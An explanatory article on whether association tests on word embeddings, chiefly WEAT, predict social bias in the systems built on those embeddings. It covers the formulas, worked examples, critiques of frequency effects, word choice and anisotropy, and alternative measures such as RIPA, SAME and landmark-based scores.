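# Do bias tests on word embeddings reveal bias in the models built on them?

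## Word vectors, the association test, and bias in a trained system

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word in language software. Programs that translate text, filter abuse or sort job applications need vectors because they work by arithmetic, which they can't do on a word's spelling. Since 2016 researchers have tested these vectors for social bias by measuring which words lie close together, for instance whether women's names lie nearer to words about family and men's names nearer to words about careers. Much of that work was motivated by the concern that bias in the vectors might become bias in the decisions of the larger systems that use them. Separate evidence addresses whether this happens and whether a score computed on the vectors can predict it.

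### Word vectors and the systems that use them

An algorithm learns the vectors by processing a large body of text and adjusting the numbers until words with similar neighbours have similar vectors. "Doctor" and "nurse" both appear near "patient" and "ward", so their vectors end up close. The algorithms word2vec, GloVe and fastText produce static embeddings, in which each word has one vector whatever sentence it appears in. Later models such as BERT produce contextual embeddings, which give each occurrence of a word its own vector, so "bank" has a different vector in a sentence about a river than in one about a loan.

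The most common bias test comes from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017). The paper used a set of static GloVe vectors that covers 2.2 million distinct words and word forms, with 300 numbers for each. The vectors were trained on about 840 billion words of web text.

Researchers usually compare two vectors by their cosine similarity. If each vector is an arrow from a common starting point, the cosine depends only on the angle between the arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors x and y with n numbers each:

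cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (length of x × length of y)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For (4, 3) and (1, 0), the top of the fraction is 4 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 4, the lengths are 5 and 1, and the cosine is 0.8. Doubling either vector would not change the cosine.

A working system takes word vectors as input and processes them further. A hate speech detector, for example, looks up the vector of every word in a post and passes these vectors through several layers of arithmetic, which multiply the incoming numbers by adjustable weights. The last layer produces one number, and the program flags the post if that number exceeds a threshold. To train the program, developers run it on thousands of posts that people have labelled hateful or harmless, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Developers may keep the word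 vectors fixed ("frozen") during training or let the procedure adjust them too. In either case, the procedure, not the developers, determines which of the 300 numbers in each vector the layers rely on, based on what reduces errors on the labelled posts.

An embedding-level test for bias, often called an "intrinsic metric", uses only the word vectors. A model-level test, or "extrinsic metric", uses what the trained system outputs or decides.

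### The Word Embedding Association Test

The usual embedding-level test is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. It needs four word lists. Two of them, X and Y, hold target words, which stand for the concepts under study, and the other two, A and B, hold attribute words. One of the ten standard tests compares mathematics with the arts:

- X (mathematics): math, algebra, geometry, calculus, equations, computation, numbers, addition
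- Y (arts): poetry, art, dance, literature, novel, symphony, drama, sculpture
- A (male): male, man, boy, brother, he, him, his, son
- B (female): female, woman, girl, sister, she, her, hers, daughter

Caliskan and colleagues used lists of words rather than single pairs because most words have several meanings, which makes any one comparison noisy. They took the lists from earlier psychological studies.

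The calculation starts with an association score for each target word w. This is the word's average cosine similarity to list A minus its average cosine similarity to list B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

With the lists above, a positive score means that the word lies nearer to the male terms. The test statistic adds up the scores in each target list and subtracts one total from the other:

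S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

Papers mostly report the effect size, d, which replaces the totals by averages and divides by the spread of the individual scores:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y together

The effect size runs from −2 to 2. A value of 0 means the two target lists have the same average score, and swapping X and Y reverses the sign.

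A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce the result. It pools the target words and splits them into two equal lists in every possible way. The p-value is the share of splits whose test statistic exceeds that of the original lists. With eight words in each list, there are 12,870 splits.

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) gives a different formula for the association test, with a maximum where the 2017 paper has a mean, although its text describes a difference in mean similarity. Later restatements, such as the one in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026), keep the mean.

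In a toy example with invented two-dimensional vectors, list A contains only "he", at (1, 0), and list B contains only "she", at (0, 1). Each average is then a single cosine.

| Target word | List | Vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| algebra | X | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| geometry | X | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| poetry | Y | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
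| dance | Y | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

The scores in X add up to 0.88 and those in Y to −0.20, so the test statistic is 1.08. The averages are 0.44 and −0.10, which differ by 0.54. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.33, so the effect size, d, is 1.65. This is close to the maximum of 2, even though "dance" has no lean and "poetry" only a slight one, because d measures the difference between the averages relative to the spread of these four scores.

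Four words allow six splits, including the real one. None of the other five reaches 1.08, so the 2017 formula gives a p-value of zero. This p-value means little, because a random split would match the real split one time in six. Real tests therefore need longer lists.

### From describing text to predicting bias

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan modelled WEAT on the Implicit Association Test, which the psychologists Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998. In that test, a person sorts words as fast as possible using two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, and in another the pairing is reversed. Most people are faster when flowers go with pleasant words, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of how strong the association is. They still disagree about how well the test measures hidden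 attitudes.

The aim in 2017 was to find out whether the associations that people show in this test also appear in ordinary text. Cosine similarity took the place of reaction time. Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on the GloVe vectors and then repeated the work on word2vec vectors from a smaller collection of Google News text. Some of their effect sizes, beside those from the human studies:

| Comparison | People | GloVe | word2vec |
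|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects, with pleasant or unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| European-American or African-American names, with pleasant or unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male or female names, with career or family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics or arts, with male or female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Young or old people's names, with pleasant or unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

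With GloVe, every association the researchers tested was significant and in the same direction as in people. With word2vec, only the test on young and old people's names failed, but the effect for African-American names fell by more than half. The researchers pointed to word2vec's smaller collection of text, in which many of the names are rare. They also warned against comparing the human and machine results directly, because an effect size from the psychological test describes variation among people, while in WEAT the "subjects" are words.

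Perhaps the most striking result came from a companion test of 50 occupations. The researchers computed how strongly each occupation's vector leaned towards female terms and compared this with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States. The correlation was 0.90. A correlation coefficient ranges from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities move together. Near 1, cases that are high on one quantity tend to be high on the other, and near −1 they tend to be low on it. Near 0, knowing one quantity gives little help in guessing the other, at least by a straight line.

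Caliskan and colleagues presented WEAT in their abstract as a method "for evaluating bias in text", but early discussion of the work also made claims about machines trained on text. In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a Princeton CITP blog post on the draft, Narayanan argued that AI trained on such text would inevitably take up its biases. In the published paper, Caliskan and colleagues were more careful, writing that résumé-screening software might absorb stereotypes and produce prejudiced outcomes. Their one example from a finished system was machine translation. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google Translate turned two Turkish sentences with that pronoun into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". This is evidence of bias in an output, but they did not measure the vectors inside Google's system, so the example cannot show that a WEAT score would have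 predicted that bias.

Other researchers soon used the score for that purpose. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues write that it went from an "indicator" of bias to a "predictor" through "a somewhat muddy logical journey". They counted 34 papers using WEAT or its version for whole sentences at the main computational linguistics and fairness conferences from January 2020 onwards. They also list known problems with the test, including its sensitivity to word frequency and to the choice of word lists. The test is still in use. Ono and colleagues list versions for images, speech and generated video, along with applications to clinical notes and legal opinions. They too justify the measurement partly on the grounds that bias spreads to downstream applications, meaning the tasks that systems perform with the vectors.

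### Bias in what a system does

Model-level tests mostly compare how well a system performs for different groups, often using precision or recall. For the hate speech detector, precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags. A performance gap is the difference between two groups on one of these measures. If the detector flags 80 of 100 hateful posts aimed at men and 70 of 100 aimed at women, recall is 80% for men and 70% for women. The gap is 10 points, and women get less protection from abuse.

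Low precision does a different kind of damage, because the system flags harmless posts. Earlier studies found that hate speech detectors did this to posts in African-American English, which exposes their writers to more censorship. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore measured the gaps in both precision and recall. They call equal precision "predictive parity" and equal recall "equality of opportunity". (Their appendix gives the false-positive rate as the formula for predictive parity, but the experiments measure precision.) To compare the groups, they labelled ten thousand English tweets by hand by whether the target was male, female or neither.

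The gaps in precision and recall can run in opposite directions. With unaltered fastText vectors, their detectors had 10 points higher precision but 6 points lower recall on hate speech aimed at men than on hate speech aimed at women. Anyone who calls a system biased therefore has to say which measure they mean.

The second model-level test that recurs in this literature is WinoBias, which concerns coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, wrote 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations and used US labour statistics to decide which occupations count as stereotypically male or female. Women made up 2% of carpenters in those figures, 38% of physicians and 95% of secretaries. A typical sentence, as *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic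 Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) gives it, is this:

"The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients."

Its partner replaces "he" with "she". The pronoun refers to the physician in both, since the person with too many clients is the one who needs to hire someone. The "he" version is pro-stereotypical, because most physicians in the statistics are men, and the "she" version is anti-stereotypical. A system that ignored gender would do equally well on both, while one that relies on stereotypes will tend to link "she" to the secretary. The bias score is the system's precision or recall on the pro-stereotypical sentences minus the same measure on the anti-stereotypical ones.

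Grammar doesn't show whom the pronoun refers to in sentences like this one, which Zhao and colleagues call Type 1, so the system needs some knowledge of the world. In Type 2 sentences, grammar is enough. In "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", "him" cannot be the secretary, because the secretary is the subject of "told". A system passes WinoBias if it is equally accurate on pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences of both types.

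None of the three systems in the 2018 paper passed. The researchers scored them by F1, a combined measure of precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, and the gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences averaged 21.1 points. On the half of the sentences reserved for the final test, a neural network that took word embeddings as input scored 74.9 on pro-stereotypical Type 1 sentences and 47.7 on anti-stereotypical ones. On Type 2 sentences it scored 88.6 and 77.3. An older system of hand-written rules had the widest gaps. Systems of that kind use counts of how often a phrase appears in male or female contexts, not word embeddings, so a large gap on WinoBias does not by itself show that the vectors are the source of the bias.

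WinoBias also has limits as a test. Its sentences are deliberately hard, with little besides gender to influence a system's answer. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary text, which offers more clues, the neural system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. They also noted that failing the test shows that a system has gender bias, but passing does not show that it has none.

### The two claims in dispute

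The case against relying on embedding-level tests consists of two claims. The first is that a score such as the WEAT effect size measures only how close some chosen words are to others, relative to the rest of the lists, in one set of vectors. The second is that the score does not track the bias of the system that uses the vectors. If so, a developer who lowers the score, or picks the embedding with the lowest one, has no good reason to expect a smaller performance gap.

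Either claim can be true without the other. A narrow score might still be useful if the same associations drove both the score and the system's bias, because the two would then rise and fall together. A broad, well-made score could fail as a predictor if, after training, the later layers did not use whatever it measures. Arguments about the formula mostly bear on the first claim. Testing the second requires experiments that measure both the vectors and the finished system in many cases and compute the correlation, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did.

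How much the second claim matters depends on what the score is used for. If the claim is true, it doesn't affect a historian who uses WEAT to study attitudes in old newspapers, because the historian makes no prediction about any system. It does matter for research on bias in language technology. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on the subject and found that 54 of them (37%) dealt with embeddings, compared with 20 for coreference resolution, the next most common task. The survey left out papers that use language software to study social attitudes in text, so the 54 are about bias in the technology.

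Blodgett and colleagues treat stereotyped and demeaning portrayals as harmful in their own right, even when no one loses a job or a loan, and recommend that other researchers do the same. They complain that many papers justify studying one behaviour by its imagined downstream effects, such as unfair filtering of résumés, but do not measure those effects. Papers on embeddings were especially prone to this, because embeddings often serve as input to other systems. Across the whole survey, 30 papers gave the unfair distribution of jobs, credit or other resources as a motive, and four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

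## What the mathematics says the association test measures

WEAT turns the angles between word vectors into a single number. Since 2019, researchers have used proofs and measurements to show that this number depends on word frequency, the words chosen for the test, and the overall shape of the cloud of vectors, as well as on the associations in the training text.

### Word frequency

A word with no gender association in the training text can still get a gendered score. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved this for vectors from skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), the usual form of word2vec, and argued that it also holds for GloVe. Their proof starts from an earlier result about what these algorithms compute. Picture a table with a row and a column for every word. Each cell records how strongly two words keep company.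 In SGNS the cell holds their pointwise mutual information (PMI), minus a constant:

PMI(w, x) = log [p(w, x) / (p(w) × p(x))]

Here p(w, x) is the probability that w and x appear near each other, and p(w) and p(x) are the probabilities that each word appears at all. PMI is zero when two words appear together exactly as often as they would by chance. Training SGNS amounts to matrix factorization, which here means finding vectors whose inner products (w·x, the numerator of the cosine formula) reproduce the cells of this table, though SGNS never builds the table itself. GloVe does much the same with the logarithms of the raw counts.

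Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word unbiased with respect to a pair such as "male" and "female" if its cells for those two words are equal. The definition covers only the chosen pairs, so a word can be unbiased for "man" and "woman" but biased for "policeman" and "policewoman". It also applies the same criterion to "queen" and "nurse", although only "queen" is female by definition.

The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the table with no reconstruction error. SGNS also learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour, and the proof assumes that these two sets differ only in scale. Equal cells then mean equal inner products, w·x = w·y. But WEAT uses cosines, which divide by the lengths of the vectors. With one male word x and one female word y, the score of w is

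s(w) = (1 / length of w) × (w·x / length of x − w·y / length of y)

Earlier work had found that the squared length of a word's vector is a linear function of the logarithm of the word's frequency. If x and y differ in frequency, they therefore differ in length, and the score is not zero even though the inner products match. (The exception is when both inner products are themselves zero.)

For example, take the made-up vectors w = (1, 0), x = (12, 9) and y = (12, 16). The inner product of w with both x and y is 12, so w is unbiased. But x has length 15 and y has length 20, so their cosines with w are 0.8 and 0.6, and the test gives w a score of 0.2 towards x, the difference between them.

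Ethayarajh and colleagues thought that this would often go unnoticed in gender tests, because words like "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most text. They expected more trouble with looser lists, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Counts from English Wikipedia suggest that the gender lists can be affected too. For four words on WEAT's standard lists, *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) reports 11.8 million uses of "he", 3.5 million of "she", 9.6 million of "his" and 5,706 of "hers".

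Real vectors meet the proof's assumptions only roughly, since a few hundred numbers per word can't reproduce such a large table exactly. Valentini and colleagues tested the effect of frequency without those assumptions. They shuffled all the words of Wikipedia into random order five times and trained SGNS and GloVe vectors on each shuffled version. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but destroys every association, so a sound measure should find no bias. They then scored about 222,000 words against WEAT's male and female lists. Common words scored as male on average, with large effects for words that occur more than about 10,000 times. Rare words scored as female with GloVe and slightly male with SGNS. They also tried a measure, based directly on PMI, that compares how often a word appears near female terms and near male terms. It showed a slight male lean at every frequency but no clear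 trend with frequency.

This experiment scored single words, but the full test compares two lists of target words. The formula subtracts one list's average score from the other's, so a lean that all the target words share cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the words in one list are more common than those in the other.

Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded from their proofs that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. The frequency argument supports only the weaker claim that an unbiased word can get a score other than zero, because the same distortion could also make a real association look smaller.

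### "Door", "curtain" and the choice of words

Ethayarajh and colleagues also examined what happens when each target list contains a single word. Call the two words' scores s₁ and s₂. The top of the effect size is s₁ − s₂. Each score lies half that distance from their average, so the standard deviation is |s₁ − s₂| / 2, and

d = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) = 2 or −2

The effect size is at its maximum in one direction or the other, however small the difference between the words. Only a perfect tie escapes, and then the formula divides zero by zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to compare "door" with "curtain":

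| Attribute words A and B | Test statistic | Effect size | p-value | Their reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0 | "door" is more male |
| girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| woman, man | 0.071 | 2 | 0 | "door" is more female |

The p-values add no information here because two target words allow only two splits, so p is 0 whenever the statistic is positive and 0.5 whenever it is negative. Listing "boyish" before "girlish" would turn the second row into an effect size of 2 with a p-value of 0, and "door" would again be more male. The pairs "masculine" and "feminine" and "man" and "woman" are both reasonable ways to represent gender, but they still produce opposite results.

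The ten standard tests have at least six words in each target list, so the forced result of 2 or −2 does not arise in them, but the dependence on word choice could still matter. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) used the part of WEAT that scores a single word to classify 320 professions in word2vec vectors as male or female. They repeated this with ten different gender pairs, including "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "gal" and "guy". Agreement among the ten pairs was 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Only about a quarter of the professions had the same classification with every pair. The classification could also change with the form of the profession word. With "she" and "he", "surgeon" was male and "surgeons" was female.

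Averaging over a list of gender words makes the result less dependent on any one of them. Random variation in training seems to be a smaller problem than the choice of gender words. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained 32 sets of vectors for each combination of text and algorithm, changing only the random starting point. Most words got consistent scores across the 32 sets, though very rare words were less likely to. The scores of related target words, such as the eight in the mathematics list, were also mostly consistent with one another. So the lists measure something stable, though another reasonable choice of gender words might measure something different.

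Longer lists also make the p-value more informative, but the permutation test still treats each target word's average similarity as one exact observation and ignores how widely the individual cosines behind it vary. In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) generated artificial data from a model with no bias and easily obtained results like those in published bias studies. They propose a statistical model that keeps the individual similarities and includes neutral words for comparison. This model gave fairly wide ranges of plausible values, and stereotyped words differed little on average from neutral ones.

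### RIPA, a replacement for the cosine

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed to replace WEAT with the relational inner product association, or RIPA. For one pair of words x and y, it is

RIPA(w) = w·(x − y) / length of (x − y)

The vector x − y points from the female word to the male one, and RIPA measures how far w extends in that direction. With several pairs, RIPA uses the main direction their difference vectors share. In the invented example above, x − y is (0, −7) and w is (1, 0), so RIPA is 0, as it should be for an unbiased word. The frequencies of x and y no longer make w look biased, because the formula doesn't divide the two inner products by different lengths.

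Under the assumptions of the earlier proof, RIPA for SGNS vectors equals a constant times log [p(w | x) / p(w | y)], where p(w | x) is the probability of finding w near x. With "man" as x and "woman" as y, it therefore reflects how much more likely the word is to appear near "man" than near "woman" in the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to compare the gender association in Wikipedia's text with the association in SGNS vectors trained on it. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength of the association was almost the same, at 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450. Negative values mean a female association, and "nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, while "doctor" moved slightly the other way, from −0.135 to −0.059.

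Their explanation is that two words can have similar vectors without often appearing together, if they share many neighbours. The vector for "nurse" may be closer to "woman" than the number of times they appear together would suggest, because both words appear near many of the same words. The exact size of this effect depends on two constants that the researchers had to estimate. Still, even a test that measures the vectors accurately may exaggerate the stereotypes in the word counts, which makes it harder to use vectors to measure bias in text.

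RIPA has no test of statistical significance. Whether an association is due to chance depends on how often the words occurred together in training, and the vectors don't contain those counts. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that WEAT's p-value is misleading because it ignores them.

They also claimed that RIPA is robust to the choice of gender pair, so that "king" and "queen" would give nearly the same result as "man" and "woman". This holds if all the pairs have about the same difference vector, which was evidently not the case in the word2vec vectors that Zhang and colleagues tested. RIPA's agreement across the ten pairs was 0.42, slightly worse than the 0.45 for the cosine score, and "surgeon" came out as male with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". RIPA removes the error from word frequency, but its result still depends on the tester's choice of words.

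### What an effect size of zero means

WEAT can also miss a bias that is there. In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) require, among other conditions, that a bias score be zero only if every target word is equally close to both groups. The score of a single word meets this condition, but they proved that WEAT's effect size can be zero even when some target words are closer to one group.

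WEAT measures whether the target words in list X lean towards the attribute terms in A more than the words in list Y do. A lean that both lists share cancels out, as do opposite leans within a list. Suppose A contains male terms and a positive score means that a word is closer to them. If the two words in X score 0.4 and 0.1, and the two words in Y also score 0.4 and 0.1, both lists average 0.25 and the effect size is 0, even though all four words lean male.

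The test can therefore confirm a stereotype but cannot rule one out. A large, significant effect size shows that the two lists differ in the predicted way, at least for the chosen words. A result near zero shows only that these two lists don't differ in that way. If every occupation in a set of vectors lay closer to "he" than to "she", a WEAT comparison of two lists of occupations could still give zero.

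The condition requires exact equality, which almost never occurs in real vectors, so nearly every list of words is biased by this standard. The theorem matters most where individual words have large leanings that cancel out.

Effect sizes above zero can mislead as well, because they depend on how much the scores vary within each list. If both words in X score 0.2 and both words in Y score −0.2, the effect size is 2. If a more stereotyped word then replaces one word in each list, so that the scores are 0.2 and 0.8 in X and −0.2 and −0.8 in Y, the difference between the averages grows from 0.4 to 1.0, but the effect size falls to 1.71.

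The 2021 paper illustrates this with occupations in BERT. Comparing "footballer" and "bishop" with "hairdresser" and "sociologist" gave an effect size of 1.73. Schröder and colleagues then replaced "bishop" with "lawmaker" and "sociologist" with "nurse", whose individual scores were more stereotyped, and reported an effect size of almost exactly zero. The formula can't produce so large a drop, because the effect size is at least 1.15 whenever both words in one list score higher than both words in the other. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues give a better example in a 2024 follow-up, *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*. They compared two selections of job titles in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and the selection in which stereotypically male and female jobs were further apart had the lower effect size. They conclude that WEAT is useful for confirming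 that a bias exists but not for measuring its size, although a very large difference between two effect sizes can still be informative.

This makes WEAT less useful for evaluating debiasing, the practice of altering vectors to reduce a measured bias. The effect size could fall because the lists differ less or because the words within them vary more, and even an effect size of zero would not show that the individual words had become neutral.

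### Vectors crowded into a narrow cone

Cosines measure similarity best when the vectors spread out about evenly in all directions. In many language models, the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, a condition called anisotropy, so even unrelated words have a high cosine. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998. Subtracting their average, (100, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

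If crowding raised every cosine by the same amount, WEAT would be unaffected, because each word's score is one average cosine minus another. The trouble comes when it affects some words more than others. Ono and colleagues tried to remove the problem by whitening the vectors before running the test. Whitening subtracts the average vector and then rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction:

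z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is the original vector, μ is the average vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. Many transformations would even out the variation. The researchers used ZCA whitening, which moves the vectors least.

They ran the ten standard WEAT tests on seven models before and after whitening, which gave 70 comparisons. Word2vec and GloVe have static vectors. The language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 have contextual vectors, so the researchers averaged each word's vectors over up to 20 sentences. The other two models are versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained with SimCSE, a method that spreads the vectors out more. The table shows the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors before whitening, and how many of the ten tests lost or gained statistical significance afterwards.

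| Model | Average cosine before whitening | Lost significance | Gained significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 3 | 0 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 1 | 0 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 1 | 3 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 2 | 1 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 3 | 2 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 2 | 3 |

In all, 12 findings lost significance, 10 gained it and 48 kept the same status. Eight of the 12 losses were in tests of European-American and African-American names. The largest reversal was in GPT-2's test of musical instruments and weapons. Before whitening, the effect size was −0.87, which would mean that weapons are more pleasant than instruments. Afterwards it was 1.05, in line with psychological tests on people.

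There is good reason to prefer the whitened result for GPT-2. The model's original vectors all pointed in nearly the same direction, and on a standard set of word pairs their cosines had a correlation of only 0.26 with human judgments of similarity. Whitening raised the correlation to 0.62.

The case is weaker for word2vec. Its vectors were hardly crowded before whitening, and whitening slightly lowered the same correlation, from 0.69 to 0.66, while slightly raising it on a second set of word pairs. Yet word2vec's effect size for mathematics and the arts fell from 0.97 to 0.09. It's hard to say which effect size is right, because whitening changes the weight of every direction in the space as well as undoing crowding. RoBERTa's vectors, by contrast, were severely crowded, but only one of its results changed. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that the severity of crowding doesn't by itself predict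 how many results will change, and they recommend reporting scores from both before and after whitening.

### Comparing scores across models

Comparing bias between models, or in one model before and after a change, requires scores on a common scale. Schröder and colleagues proved that the single-word score doesn't have one. Its largest possible value equals the distance between the average male vector and the average female vector, after scaling each word's vector to length 1. If the two averages are close together in a model, no word can get a high score, however strongly it leans. In the 2024 paper they measured this distance in ten language models and reported values from 0.198 to 5.206. Vectors scaled to length 1 cannot give a distance above 2, so the researchers seem to have left out the scaling, and the true range must be narrower. The effect size avoids this problem because it has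 a fixed range, but it gets that range by dividing by the variation among the scores.

The difficulty also arises between versions of the same model. Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on data for one task. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, argue that association scores from before and after fine-tuning are not directly comparable, because the extra training reshapes the space of vectors. Fine-tuning stretches and bends the space as well as rotating it, so a score can change without any real change in bias. Rotation alone would not affect the scores, because it leaves all the angles unchanged.

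They solve this by choosing 1,000 neutral "anchor" sentences and representing each sentence as a list of its cosine similarities to them. Each version of the model computes these similarities from its own vectors. The first number in the list is the similarity to anchor sentence 1 in both versions, so the lists are comparable even if the underlying vectors are not. Using these lists, the researchers measure whether sentences about a social group are closer to positive sentences, such as "This person is trustworthy", or to negative ones. The bias shift is the fine-tuned model's result minus the original model's.

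The researchers tested the measure on versions of Llama, Meta's open language model. They fine-tuned one copy on harmful data and another on harmless data, then blended the two copies' weights in five proportions, which gave seven versions running from safe to harmful. The task was to identify the versions whose written answers had become more biased. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the bias shift scored 0.96 on one benchmark, while a sentence version of WEAT applied to the unconverted vectors scored 0.78. The improvement required both the landmarks and a second change, which was to replace cosines with straight-line distances. When the researchers kept the landmarks but went back to cosines, the score fell to 0.78. The older score therefore carried some information despite the problem of comparability.

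### What a better score could show

One reply to these criticisms is that they apply to particular formulas, which better ones can replace. RIPA deals with word frequency, whitening deals with anisotropy, and landmarks deal with fine-tuning. To deal with cancellation, Schröder and colleagues (2021) proposed a score called SAME. It takes the cosine between each target word's vector and the direction from one group's average vector to the other's, then averages the absolute values. Opposite leanings therefore no longer cancel, and the score is zero only if every word is neutral.

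These repairs don't produce a single agreed measure. In the invented example, where w is (1, 0), x is (12, 9) and y is (12, 16), RIPA is 0 but SAME is 0.71. The two measures disagree because they rest on different definitions of bias in a vector. For Ethayarajh and colleagues, a word is unbiased if it appears alongside "male" and "female" equally in the text, so the lengths of the vectors matter. Schröder and colleagues object that nobody has shown how the information in a vector's length affects fairness when a system uses the vectors. They add that some applications, such as grouping similar documents, compare vectors by cosine. For those applications, a cosine score measures something the system uses. For a system that passes the vectors through further trained layers, neither definition establishes which parts of the vectors will affect its decisions.

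Better measurement could still change how researchers interpret the prediction experiments. Random error in a score weakens its correlation with anything else. If the true correlation between bias in the vectors and bias in the system were 0.6, but random error made up half the variation in the vector score, the measured correlation would be only about 0.42 (0.6 times the square root of 0.5), even with a perfect measure of the system. A weak correlation with WEAT might therefore reflect error in the score more than a weak connection between the two biases. In 2024 Schröder and colleagues raised a similar possibility and left it open.

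But a score can be consistent and still be unrelated to what a system does. Work on a different property of language models shows how much geometric measures can differ in this respect. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) compared four measures of how much a model uses the same representations for different languages, and checked whether each was associated with how well skills learned in one language carried over to another. One measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with this outcome and remained associated with it after controlling for model size and family, while another showed no association.

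For bias, the same check requires data on how the systems behave. Jeliński and colleagues found that their bias shift was significantly correlated with bias in the models' outputs in 15 of 18 settings, but they still describe it as a proxy to use alongside tests of the output. Ono and colleagues did not test any system's outputs, and they leave open whether whitening makes WEAT a better predictor of bias in the tasks that systems perform.

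## How a system can ignore, recover or add to the bias in its word vectors

An embedding-level test measures only the word vectors, not the weights a system learns from its labelled training data. Two systems built on the same vectors therefore get the same score, no matter how differently they treat people.

### One set of vectors, two systems

Suppose an invented hiring program represents each applicant by two numbers, skill and gender, where gender is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. It ranks applicants by a weighted sum:

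score = w₁ × skill + w₂ × gender

| Applicant | Vector | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | (3, +1) | 3 | 2.5 |
| Man | (3, −1) | 3 | 3.5 |

With the first weights, equally skilled men and women get the same score, but with the second, the man scores 1 point higher. An association test would not flag these vectors in either case. A word for skill, at (1, 0), has a cosine of 0 with both "woman", at (0, 1), and "man", at (0, −1), so it has no gender association.

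The difference comes from the labels. If past ratings recorded skill alone, training would produce weights of (1, 0). If past assessors took half a point off every woman's rating and added half a point to every man's, weights of (1, −0.5) would reproduce those ratings exactly. Biased labels are therefore a source of bias separate from the vectors.

There is evidence that real systems also carry information they don't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property out of a model's vectors. The probes found linguistic properties that the task did not require, and much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings, not from training on the task. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses the property.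 *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes checking this more directly by deleting the property from the vectors and measuring how the model's performance changes. Both papers deal with linguistic properties, so they support the general mechanism but not any particular claim about gender.

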